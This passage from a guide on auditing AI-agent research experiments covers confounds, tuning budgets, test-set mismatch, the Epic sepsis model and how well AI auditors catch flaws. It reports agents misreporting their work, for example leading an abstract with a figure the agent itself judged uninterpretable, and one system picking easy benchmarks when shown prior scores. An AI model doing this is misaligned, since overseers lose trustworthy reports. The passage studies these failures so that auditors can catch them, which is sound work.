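Selectivity can also change a comparison between parts of a model. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second layer, but that the second-layer probes were substantially more selective. An agent that compared only the accuracies could wrongly conclude that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

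A control with random labels tests only for memorisation. If every sentence about one topic also has a certain length, a selective probe could still be detecting length, so the auditor also has to check for nuisance variables.

### Finding differences between the arms

A comparison between methods can be confounded even when both arms use the same clean data. The auditor should go through these steps:

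1. Collect each arm's settings, code version, library versions, prompts and complete list of runs.
2. Compare the files automatically. A basic version is `diff old/config.yaml new/config.yaml`, but settings left at their defaults may not appear in either file, so it is safer to have the code print every setting when it runs.
3. Use the logs to add differences that no settings file contains, such as hours of computing, the number of settings the agent tried, and bugs it fixed in only one arm.
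4. Decide for each difference whether to match it or cross it. Matching makes it the same in both arms, and crossing runs every combination.
5. Rerun the comparison and see how much of the gap remains.

| Difference | Usual remedy |
|---|---|
| Tuning budget | Give both arms the same number of trials, or cross it with the method |
| Compute | Match the total training cost, or cross it with the method |
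| Prompt length | Add irrelevant text to the shorter prompt |
| Random seed and data order | Use the same set of several seeds and orders in both arms |
| Software version | Rerun both arms in the same environment |

Some of these remedies require judging what the manuscript claims. If a new method uses a larger model, training both arms for the same number of steps gives the new method more compute. Matching total compute instead gives the smaller model more steps. The two comparisons test different claims, and the manuscript should state which one it is testing.

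Prompt length can confound an alignment experiment. Suppose an agent tests whether a warning against deception makes a language model more honest, and the warning adds 300 words to the prompt. Any change in behaviour might be due to the longer prompt. A third arm with 300 words of unrelated instructions would help separate the effect of the warning from the effect of length.

The number of runs grows quickly if the auditor crosses every difference. Six differences with two values each make 2⁶, or 64, combinations, before any repeats with other seeds. The auditor should therefore match whatever is easy to match, such as the software version, and cross only the one or two factors most likely to explain the gap.

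### A gain that came from tuning

Suppose an agent reports that its new method is 84% accurate and the old one 80%. The trace shows that the agent tried 50 settings for the new method and 5 for the old one. To separate the effect of the method from the effect of tuning, the auditor asks for results from the old method with 50 settings and the new one with 5. The auditor also asks the agent to choose the settings on validation data each time, because picking the best of many test scores would inflate the result.

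| | 5 settings tried | 50 settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| New method | 80.5% | 84.0% |

The agent had compared the top left cell with the bottom right one. When both methods have the same budget, either 5 or 50, the new method is ahead by only half a point. The larger budget adds 3.5 points to either method. So 3.5 of the reported 4 points came from tuning, and with 10,000 test rows, the remaining half point is small enough to be chance.

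The missing cells could have come out differently. If the old method had reached only 80.5% with 50 settings, the new method's lead would have been half a point with little tuning and 3.5 points with a lot. Statisticians call this dependence on tuning an interaction. The gain would then be real, but only for people who can do that much tuning, and the claim should include that condition.

The auditor should count all work that used the score as feedback, including informal changes. An agent may record "no tuning" for a method after rewriting its code 40 times and keeping the changes that helped.

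### Confounded comparisons in agent-run experiments

Agents do produce unfair comparisons of this kind. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave 100 research tasks to eight combinations of language model and agent software. They built a judge agent that read the code, logs, data and report from each of the 800 runs. It had to cite evidence for every fault, such as a line in a log or a name in the code.

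In one run, the agent compared two models for forecasting from weather and calendar data, LightGBM (a fast model made of decision trees) and an LSTM (a neural network for sequences). It gave only LightGBM the recent values of the quantity being forecast. A code comment reads "the lag/rolling go to the shallow model only", and the agent's own analysis had found that the value from one hour earlier was the most useful feature. The agent reported an average error of 5.95% for LightGBM and 48.79% for the LSTM, and concluded that deep networks were unnecessary. Because the models had different features, this run can't show which is better. An auditor would have to rerun the comparison with the same features for both.

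A different agent designed a controller, tried 15 settings for it and kept the best. It didn't put equal effort into tuning the baseline, and it allowed its own controller three times the baseline's peak gain (how strongly a controller can react to an error). The unequal tuning is a confound like the one in the worked example, and the higher gain limit is a second unfair advantage.

In a third run, an agent claimed that wavelets, a way of separating coarse and fine detail in an image, made an object detector 9.8 times better. The detector with wavelets had 1.5 times as many parameters, so its size could explain some of the gain. The scores were only 0.015 without wavelets and 0.150 with them, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so neither detector was of much use.

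A baseline can also be broken. One agent reported that a simple model's error was 22.4% lower than an LSTM's in forecasting heating and cooling demand. The LSTM's R² (the share of the variation it explains) was only 0.076, although the agent noted that more than 0.6 was typical. The agent wrote in its self-review that the baseline was almost certainly broken and "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable", but it still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

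According to the judge, agents identified a serious flaw in their own work and failed to correct it in 82.5% of the runs. That figure covers all kinds of flaws and depends on the judge's accuracy, but it suggests that an auditor could first do a quick comparison of the agent's self-review with the abstract.

Researchers can also disclose a confound they couldn't remove. Dong does this in a study of AI auditors, where changing the auditor model also changed its sampling settings. Readers then know that the gap between auditors may not be due to the model alone.

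### Why scanners miss confounds

The leakage scanners described earlier would have passed most of these experiments, because the code for a confounded experiment can be correct. In the LSTM comparison, each model could have used a proper split and correct feature calculations, but the comparison was still confounded because one model received information the other did not. A data-flow scanner does not check whether two models receive the same features.

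A program can find some comparison confounds if somebody instructs it to list every setting that differs between the arms and count the runs in each. It can't determine from the list alone which differences are part of the method and which are accidental. For example, an extra 300 words in a prompt might be the treatment under test or a side effect of it.

The information needed to spot a confound in the data may not be in the code or the settings. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to tell which department at Mount Sinai had taken an X-ray, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. Pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41.1%) than among emergency patients (32.8%), so the department was another possible shortcut for predicting pneumonia. The researchers discovered only afterwards, by looking at the images, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers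 and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

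## Checking that the test data match the claim

An experiment without leakage or confounds can still support the wrong conclusion if its test cases are easier, older or narrower than the cases in the claim. For example, an agent might test the readmission model on one hospital group's patients from 2019 to 2022 and then claim that it works for patients in general. Even if the code is correct, the test covers a smaller population than the claim does.

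Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) distinguish this fault from an ordinary limit on generalisation. If the agent had claimed only that the model works for this hospital group, a poor result in another country wouldn't make the claim wrong. An auditor therefore needs to know exactly which cases the claim covers.

### Comparing the claim with the test set

The auditor should write down the population in the claim before looking at the test data, and then compare the two:

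| | Population in the claim | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Patients at any hospital | Patients of one hospital group |
| Period | Patients leaving hospital from now on | 2019 to 2022 |
| Exclusions | None | Stays with no doctors' notes or with missing blood tests |
| Outcome | Return to any hospital within 30 days | Return to the same hospital group within 30 days |

The last row is easy to overlook. A patient who falls ill again and goes to a competing hospital counts as a success in this dataset, so the model learns to predict something slightly different from readmission.

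Exclusions are often visible only in the code, where they can come from `dropna`, a filter, or a merge that keeps only matching rows. Printing the number of rows and the average outcome after every such step is a good check. If the raw file has 10,000 stays with a readmission rate of 15%, and 8,000 stays with a rate of 12% remain after the agent drops incomplete records, the 2,000 dropped stays had a rate of 27%, so the agent has removed many of the sickest patients.

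### Scoring subgroups and reweighting

To find out whether a mismatch matters, the auditor scores the model separately on each type of case. If a share *w* of the claimed population belongs to each group, and the model's accuracy in that group is *a*, its expected accuracy in the whole population is

accuracy = Σ *w* × *a*

For example, suppose a model is right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones:

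| | Accuracy | Share of test set | Share of claimed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| Hard cases | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| All cases | | **91.5%** | **77.5%** |

The agent would report 91.5%, and people who used the model would see 77.5%.

The mix of easy and hard cases can reverse a comparison between methods. Suppose a new method scores 96% on easy cases and 50% on hard ones, and an old method scores 90% and 70%. On a test set with 90% easy cases and 10% hard ones, the new method scores 91.4% and the old one 88%. On an even mix, the new method scores 73% and the old one 80%.

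Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because it relies heavily on the few hard cases in the test set. If only 100 of 1,000 test rows are hard, the standard error rises from 0.8 points for the original mix to 2.5 points for the even mix. The reweighted estimate is then about as precise as one from 280 rows drawn at random from the claimed population.

The auditor has to define the groups without using the model's errors. If "hard" means "the cases this model got wrong", the accuracy on hard cases is zero by definition. The auditor can instead group cases by, for example, the patient's age, the number of earlier diagnoses, or whether two doctors disagreed about the case.

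Reweighting also can't make up for a group that is missing from the test set, such as the borderline cases in the autism study mentioned earlier. The auditor can only calculate a range for the model's accuracy. If the agent excluded 20% of the population and the model was right on 91.5% of the rest, its accuracy on everyone could be anywhere from 73.2% to 93.2%. If the claim needs a narrower range, somebody has to collect the missing cases.

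The formula works for accuracy, and for recall if the shares refer to positive cases only. It doesn't work for the AUC, which also depends on comparisons between patients in different groups.

### Training a classifier to tell the datasets apart

When the data have hundreds of columns, an auditor may not know which differences to look for. A classifier can search for them if the auditor has some records from the claimed population. These records don't need labels, so records of recent patients will do even if their outcomes are still unknown.

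1. Combine the test rows with the target rows and remove the outcome column.
2. Label each row by the dataset it came from.
3. Train a classifier to predict that label, and measure its AUC by cross-validation.
4. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5, find out which columns the classifier relied on.

An AUC near 0.5 means this classifier couldn't distinguish the two datasets. With 1,000 rows from each, the standard error at chance level is about 0.013, so even an AUC of 0.55 would be good evidence of a difference.

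However, the classifier's AUC is a poor guide to how much a mismatch affects the model's score. If the hospital began recording sodium to one more decimal place in 2023, a classifier could separate old records from new ones almost perfectly, although the extra digit makes no difference to a readmission prediction. The hospital-specific signals in chest X-rays would also let a classifier separate images from different hospitals. In the example with easy and hard cases, by contrast, a classifier that used only whether each case was hard would have an AUC of 0.7, yet the model's accuracy would fall by 14 points.

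The classifier's individual predictions are more useful. If *p* is its estimated probability that a test row came from the target data, the auditor can give that row the weight

weight = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (number of test rows/number of target rows)

and recalculate the model's accuracy with these weights. For the hard cases in the example, the weight is 5, and for the easy ones it is 0.56, which gives 77.5% again. If the weighted score is close to the original, the differences that the classifier found probably don't matter much. If the classifier separates the datasets almost perfectly, the weights become useless, because hardly any test rows resemble the target rows. The auditor should then remove harmless columns, such as dates and record formats, and try again.

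The test can also miss a serious mismatch, because it compares only the inputs. If two hospitals have identical patients but define the outcome differently, the classifier won't detect the difference.

### The Epic sepsis model

A difference in how the outcome was defined seems to explain much of the best-known failure of this kind in medicine. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, offered hospitals a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of American hospitals were using it.

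*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It measured an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. The model identified just 183 septic patients whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics.

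One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and hospitals and departments bill differently. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official criteria and ignored any alert that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to patients. A larger or reweighted sample with the same labels would have had the same problem.

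The mismatch may not explain the whole gap. The original model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, which is close to being an illegitimate feature if the claim is that the model warns doctors before they suspect sepsis.

The model's performance also varied between hospitals and possibly over time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its AUC in external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's summary, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses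 said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives the change in patients as one possible cause.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It trains on each hospital's own patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems:

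| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC per stay | AUC per prediction | Precision at 60% recall | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 0.72 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 0.79 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 0.76 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 0.83 | 20% | 20.0% |

The second version did better than the first at each of the same four sites, where the first version's AUC per stay ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new results also agree fairly well with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

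The claim still needs to specify which predictions and which patients it covers. The AUC is much lower when calculated over individual 15-minute predictions than over whole stays, and a nurse responding to individual alerts may care more about the lower figure. The researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases. If the claim covers every patient with sepsis, those cases count as missed, and recall at the chosen cut-off falls from 60% to about 42%.

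All four sites had tuned the model on their own past patients, so the study supports a claim only about locally tuned versions. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

### Letting an agent choose its benchmarks

When people give an AI agent a dataset, they at least know where the test cases came from. An agent that picks its own benchmarks can create a mismatch between the test data and the claim by picking easy ones. Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 for this, using 20 versions of their task with coloured shapes, ranging from easy to extreme. The harder versions had longer sequences, more symbols and more complex rules.

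The researchers gave each benchmark a random five-letter name and shuffled the list for every run. They asked the systems to select four benchmarks. They also showed the systems a supposed best previous score for each benchmark on the list, with higher scores for easier benchmarks. In a second condition, they left out these scores. Each system had 1,000 runs per condition, but in some runs it didn't name specific benchmarks.

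The AI Scientist v2 named benchmarks in 350 runs with reference scores and 308 without:

| Difficulty | Share of selections with reference scores | Without them | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% | +29.1 |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% | −1.5 |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% | −11.1 |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% | −9.2 |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% | −7.4 |

Without reference scores, the system could not tell which benchmarks were easy, so an even spread would be expected. Once it had the scores, it strongly favoured the easy benchmarks. Suppose a method is 95%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% accurate on the five levels. Its average accuracy would be 79% with equal shares of each level, but 84.6% with The AI Scientist v2's selections.

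The system may have chosen easy benchmarks because it treated high reference scores as a sign that a benchmark was well established, not because it was trying to make its method look good. A high reference score leaves little room for improvement, so an easy benchmark is a poor choice for beating the previous best by a wide margin. Either reason would have the same effect on the reported accuracy.

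Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy or hard benchmarks. It took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a selection, and in 79.6% of 927 runs without reference scores. The researchers had shuffled the list, so taking the first four amounted to a random draw. In ordinary use, nobody shuffles the list, and a person may well put the most familiar or easiest benchmarks at the top.

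An auditor should find the list of candidate benchmarks in the trace and ask for results on some that the agent passed over. An even better approach is to choose the benchmarks before the agent starts, or to draw them at random from all those that fit the claim. The auditor should also check that the agent ran the benchmarks it named, since both systems sometimes replaced the supplied data with their own.

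### Whether agents' methods work outside the search

An agent that spends days improving a score may find a method that works only on the data used to compute that score. The best recent evidence on this comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods that reduce unwanted behaviour in small language models. The ten behaviours included deception, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and obeying prompt injections (instructions hidden in a document).

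The agents optimised three to five benchmarks at once for each behaviour. The researchers then tested the resulting methods in three settings outside the search:

- On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours.
- In open-ended conversations run by an auditing tool called Petri, the chosen method did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison.
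- The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

These results are encouraging, and the Petri test is fairly independent because the researchers didn't use it to choose the methods. But an untrained model is a weak baseline, and the researchers didn't test whether the improvements persist after further training on other tasks.

The methods transferred much less well when agents optimised a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. One team worked only on a prompt-injection benchmark, and its method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, where the negative figure means the model became worse.

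The researchers repeated this for jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team optimising a different benchmark. The median agent closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three benchmarks. On benchmarks the teams hadn't seen, the winning methods' average change in score was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. It would therefore have been wrong to claim that any of the three teams had "reduced jailbreaks", even though their benchmark scores were accurate.

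Even when agents optimise several benchmarks, further gains may not transfer. On Petri's deception measure, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7. The difference between the two methods is well within the margin of error. The researchers tested only four methods for each of two behaviours, so they treat this as an open question.

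In an earlier Anthropic experiment, agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant that it reached its full ability. Anthropic reported that the agents scored 0.97 and two human researchers scored 0.23, using small Qwen models and a chat dataset. According to The Decoder's headline, the results then "vanished in production". Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck is now designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting.

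Agents may also carry old findings into a new setting without checking them. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent first tuned a small image model on CIFAR-10 and then moved to a larger model on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten. Turning off mixup, which trains a model on blends of two images, had raised accuracy by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10, but turning it on raised accuracy by 0.77 points on CIFAR-100. The agent kept its old settings until a person prompted it to retest them. The dataset and the model size changed together, so this comparison can't show which caused the reversal. The paper recommends recording the conditions under which each finding held and retesting the most important findings whenever those conditions change.

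Some researchers now build a transfer test into their experiments. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) kept two recommendation datasets out of the agents' search and later trained the agents' designs on them from scratch. It also tested the agents' changes to a training method for coding models on 632 programming tasks that had not been used in the selection.

An auditor should check how much tuning a transfer test allows. The recommendation designs went through a round of calibration on the new datasets, so the paper describes the results as transfer with calibration, not as an independent test. The results can support only the claim that the designs work on new data after tuning. Where no transfer test exists, the agent should narrow the claim. For example, *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes training algorithms that agents developed mainly on mathematics problems, and acknowledges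 that the algorithms' value for dialogue, programming and tool use is not yet established.

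## What AI auditors catch and what they flag wrongly

Unlike the code scanners described earlier, a language model can read a manuscript and its code together, and several research groups now use one as an auditor. The better auditors find most flawed experiments but also flag many sound ones, so recall alone doesn't show how reliable they are without the false positive rate.

### How an AI auditor works

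Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, describe an auditor called ReAgent, which checks agent-written papers against their code. It works roughly like this:

1. It turns each claim in the paper into a structured record of the method, dataset, settings, measure and reported result.
2. It reads the README, configuration files and main scripts to learn how the code runs, and then examines the parts that matter for the claims.
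3. It links each claim to the code that should support it and notes anything missing or different.
4. For claims about results, it writes down what to run and what output to expect. A second agent then sets up the software and runs the experiment. This agent may correct a file path, for example, but may not change the method.
5. It compares the output with the claim and reports a verdict, along with the commands, logs and files behind it.

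For the readmission system, such an auditor would look for the versions with and without doctors' notes, check whether anything else differs between them, and run both to see whether recall rises from 60% to 66%.

A paper may be correct even if the output doesn't match its reported result. One repository listed an image quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent got 30.66. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent could run only the last part of the experiment and labelled the claim "blocked" instead of "mismatched".

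Linking claims to evidence is hard because the same number can occur in many places. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's paper that reported a score of 0.1000. The agent's files contained this value 24 times, but the closest match was a configuration setting unrelated to the score. In the study's sample, about four in five unsupported numbers existed somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, measure or run. A program that only checked whether a number appeared in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

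### Three auditors on the same repositories

Shen and colleagues tested ReAgent on AutoSOTA, a public collection of 188 repositories that research agents had produced. They could not audit 92 of them because the dataset or trained model was unavailable (79 cases), there was no code (10), or there was no report (3). Of the other 96, 28 had at least one inconsistency between the paper and the code. The most common inconsistency, with 10 cases, was a method that worked differently from its description. Seven cases were leakage.

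The researchers compared ReAgent with OpenAI's coding agent Codex and with their adaptation of Luo and colleagues' auditor. All three used GPT-5.4. The counts in this table are calculated from the published recall and accuracy.

| Auditor | Flawed repositories flagged, of 28 | Sound repositories flagged, of 68 | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from Luo and colleagues | 28 (100%) | 66 (97%) | 30% | 31.25% |
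| Codex | 19 (68%) | 47 (69%) | 29% | 41.67% |
| ReAgent | 23 (82%) | 16 (24%) | 59% | 78.13% |

The adapted auditor flagged 94 of the 96 repositories, so its perfect recall means almost nothing. Codex flagged sound repositories about as often as flawed ones. ReAgent was clearly better than both, although two in five of its flags were wrong. Its accuracy is less impressive than it looks, since an auditor that flagged nothing would have been 71% accurate.

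The comparison is a little unfair to Luo and colleagues, who designed their auditor to detect four specific flaws and not inconsistencies in general. Asking about several flaws also makes false alarms add up. In their own tests with traces and code, the false positive rates for the four flaws were 22%, 29%, 42% and 27%. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a sound project would be

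1 − 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.58 × 0.73 = 77%

An auditor that asks dozens of questions therefore needs a very low false positive rate on each.

ReAgent's figures are uncertain too. With only 28 flawed repositories, a 95% interval for its recall runs from about 64% to 92%. To decide which repositories were flawed, the researchers had three Claude models search for candidate problems, which three of the researchers then checked. The researchers also inspected the repositories in which the models had found nothing, but they may still have missed subtle leaks. If an auditor had found one of those leaks, it would have been counted as a false alarm. All the repositories also came from one system, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

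### Why rerunning the code isn't enough

The code in 33 of the 96 repositories reproduced the reported numbers. Eight of these 33 (24%) still had an inconsistency between paper and code, compared with 20 of the other 63 (32%). Successful reproduction was therefore only weak evidence that the paper described the experiment correctly. This is to be expected especially with leakage, because leaky code produces the same inflated score each time it runs.

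ReAgent found seven of the eight by reading the code. It looks for faults that are easy to miss in a rerun. For example, one paper credited an improvement to features based on each person's estimated chance of receiving a treatment, but the code used a different technique.

A careless rerun can also cause a false alarm. One repository reported an AUC increase from 99.31% to 99.42%. ReAgent ran the official evaluation and got 99.42%. Codex ran a simplified version to save computing power and wrongly concluded that the improvement was unverifiable.

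Language models can be fairly good at judging whether a rerun succeeded. In *RECLAIM* (2026), agents tried to reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, and a language model graded each attempt. Its verdicts on whether a claim had been reproduced agreed with human graders' at an F1 of 0.82 over 396 runs. Only one person graded each run, so it isn't clear how well two people would have agreed. The result is also weak evidence that language models can detect leakage, since a leaky experiment can still be reproduced perfectly.

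### What higher recall costs

Precision depends on how common flaws are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 experiments are flawed, and an auditor has ReAgent's recall and false positive rate. It will flag about 82 flawed experiments and 212 sound ones, so only 28% of its flags will be right, compared with 59% in the test. In general,

odds that a flagged experiment is flawed = odds before the audit × (recall/false positive rate)

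The ratio in brackets is about 3.5 for ReAgent and about 1 for Codex, so Codex's flags left the odds almost unchanged. This ratio is better than recall alone for comparing auditors.

A simple way to raise recall is to have the model read the same work several times and flag it if any reading finds a serious fault. Dong tested this on short Python functions that had passed the tests their author could see. Of these, 110 failed hidden tests and 150 passed. With one reading, the model flagged 10.7% of the faulty functions. With eight, it flagged 30.0%, but also 16.0% of the correct ones. If the readings had been independent and the faults equally hard to see, it would have flagged about 60% of the faulty functions after eight readings, so it seems to have kept missing the same faults.

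Dong ran a similar test on code for scientific problems, with 81 faulty and 150 correct programs:

| Code and instructions | Readings | Recall | False positive rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short functions | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% | 1.9 |
| Short functions, three auditors pooled | 20 | 48.2% | 36.0% | 1.3 |
| Scientific code, whole problem as the task | 8 | 87.7% | 68.7% | 1.3 |
| Scientific code, one step as the task | 8 | 72.8% | 36.0% | 2.0 |
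| Scientific code, one step as the task | 1 | 61.7% | 19.8% | 3.1 |

Each scientific program solved one step of a larger problem. When the instructions presented the whole problem as the task, the auditor sometimes flagged a correct program for not solving all of it. Naming the step as the task removed almost half of the false alarms but also lowered recall. Going from one reading to eight then raised recall by 11 points and the false positive rate by 16. That might still be worthwhile if a missed fault does much more harm than a false alarm, and the harm of a false alarm depends partly on how long people need to check each flag.

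Better instructions can sometimes improve recall and the false positive rate together. Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, studied backtests, which measure how a trading strategy would have done on past data. They made 48 pairs of backtests that were the same except for one planted flaw, and gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the code for each with three different prompts:

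| Prompt | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No list of possible flaws | 72.9% | 93.8% |
| List of eight possible flaws | 100% | 20.8% |
| List, plus a note that sound backtests are common | 100% | 0% |

With the list of leakage types, the model found all six cases in which the code had preprocessed the training and test data together, but it found only one without the list. This is a good reason to name every type of leakage in an auditor's instructions instead of asking whether anything looks wrong.

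Many of the false alarms came from auditors treating safeguards as evidence of leakage. In one case, an auditor flagged non-overlapping labels and a 21-day gap between training and test data, both of which are meant to prevent leakage. Telling DeepSeek to act as a "skeptical reviewer" instead of an "auditor" raised false alarms from 0 to 5 out of 48 sound backtests, with no gain in recall, which was already 100%. GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, also had 100% recall with the third prompt, but it flagged 38 of the 48 sound backtests.

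The perfect scores don show that audits of real code would be perfect, because the backtests were synthetic and the list contained exactly the eight types of flaw the researchers had planted. But the paired design is valuable because a test with only flawed cases can't detect an auditor that flags everything. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), for instance, reports that several language models all flagged leakage in a published gesture-recognition study. They may well have been right, but a test on one flawed study can't measure how often they would wrongly flag sound studies.

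A person who questions the auditor can sometimes clear a false alarm. In one session of a study by Queen and colleagues, a reviewer pointed an audit agent to a figure that contradicted one of its findings, and the agent withdrew the finding. The study gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four who had the agent and the full records found an average of 3.5 errors each, and the four who had only the paper and code found 0.25. The groups were tiny and differed in their access to records as well as to the agent, so the agent may not explain the whole difference.

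### Faults in results and data files

Dong also compared the model with ordinary programs in two preregistered studies, fixing the hypotheses and methods before collecting the model's answers. The first used 74 reports of scientific calculations, each in a clean and a faulty version. A program that traced numbers to their sources caught all 49 faulty reports that disagreed with other files, but none of the 25 whose fabrications were the same in every file.

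The model caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report said 1,000. Two of the 23 flags rested on wrong calculations, so 21 were correct for valid reasons.

The model also flagged 12 of the 74 clean reports. Eight of these flags identified real mistakes that Dong had made in preparing the reports, such as a wrong unit label, and the other four were the model's errors. Anyone measuring a false positive rate should therefore check the flags on supposedly sound experiments before counting them as false alarms.

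The second study used 280 tables, each with 120 rows and a description of its columns. Half of the tables had one of seven planted faults, with 20 tables per fault. The model flagged 65 of the 140 faulty tables (46%) and 4 of the 140 clean ones (3%). A validation program based on the column descriptions flagged 92 faulty tables and no clean ones. Together they flagged 112.

The model found none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows or the 20 with a shuffled target column. Duplicated rows can cause leakage. To find one by reading, the model would have to compare up to 7,140 pairs of rows, but a program can find it almost instantly by hashing the rows. A simple predictive model can often expose a shuffled target, because it will score at chance on data that should be predictable.

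The model was more useful when detecting a fault required some knowledge of the subject. In one table, it flagged an average radius of 1.6 as impossible for three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres. The planted fault was a change of units in that cell.

These results need independent replication. Dong is the sole author, the files were small, and one model wrote all the audited programs. Language models made every judgement that needed a rater, including whether a flag was sound, and one of the raters was the agent that had designed the studies. Hidden tests or planted faults determined which items counted as faulty, so the main counts depend less on those ratings.

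Other studies also found that programs make fewer mistakes than language models but can check fewer claims. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) converted claims such as "A beats B on every dataset" into executable tests. The tests detected all 553 errors that the researchers had planted in tables and raised no false alarms on 19 sound controls. Two language-model judges found 342 and 319 of the errors. But the researchers could write a faithful test and connect it to evidence for only 54 of 243 claims.

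Alfaqeeh and colleagues found the same pattern when tracing numbers to their sources. A language model recognised more of the correctly sourced numbers than their program did, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. Human annotators could trace most of the numbers that the program had failed to verify (57% in one sample and 72% in another). An auditor should therefore look more closely at unverified numbers, because treating them as false would lead to many unfair accusations.

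### Differences between papers and their code

The studies so far mostly used agents' work or planted faults. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real discrepancies between published papers and their code, reported on GitHub or in attempts to reproduce the papers. They added 543 synthetic ones and asked 22 language models to list the discrepancies between each paper and its code. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real ones.

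There was no set of papers known to have no discrepancies, so the study can't give a false positive rate. Instead, the researchers checked what three models had reported about 20 papers:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.9% | 55.8% |

The recall figures are probably too high, because they are measured against only the 129 discrepancies that people or at least one of these models found. As in Dong's tests, the models that found more discrepancies also made more mistakes.

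The models had the most trouble with important steps that were in the code but missing from the paper. Leakage is often in this category, since a paper may not mention that feature selection came before the data split. A model can search the code for a step that the paper describes, but to find an important omission it has to pick out what matters from hundreds of undocumented details. The models also did worse on longer inputs, and most did worse on papers from 2025, possibly because the older papers were in their pretraining data.

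The best current models would probably do better, especially if they could run code, which the models in this test could not. The test covered only conflicts between the paper and the code, so it excluded ordinary bugs and any leakage the paper openly described.

### Auditing the benchmarks themselves

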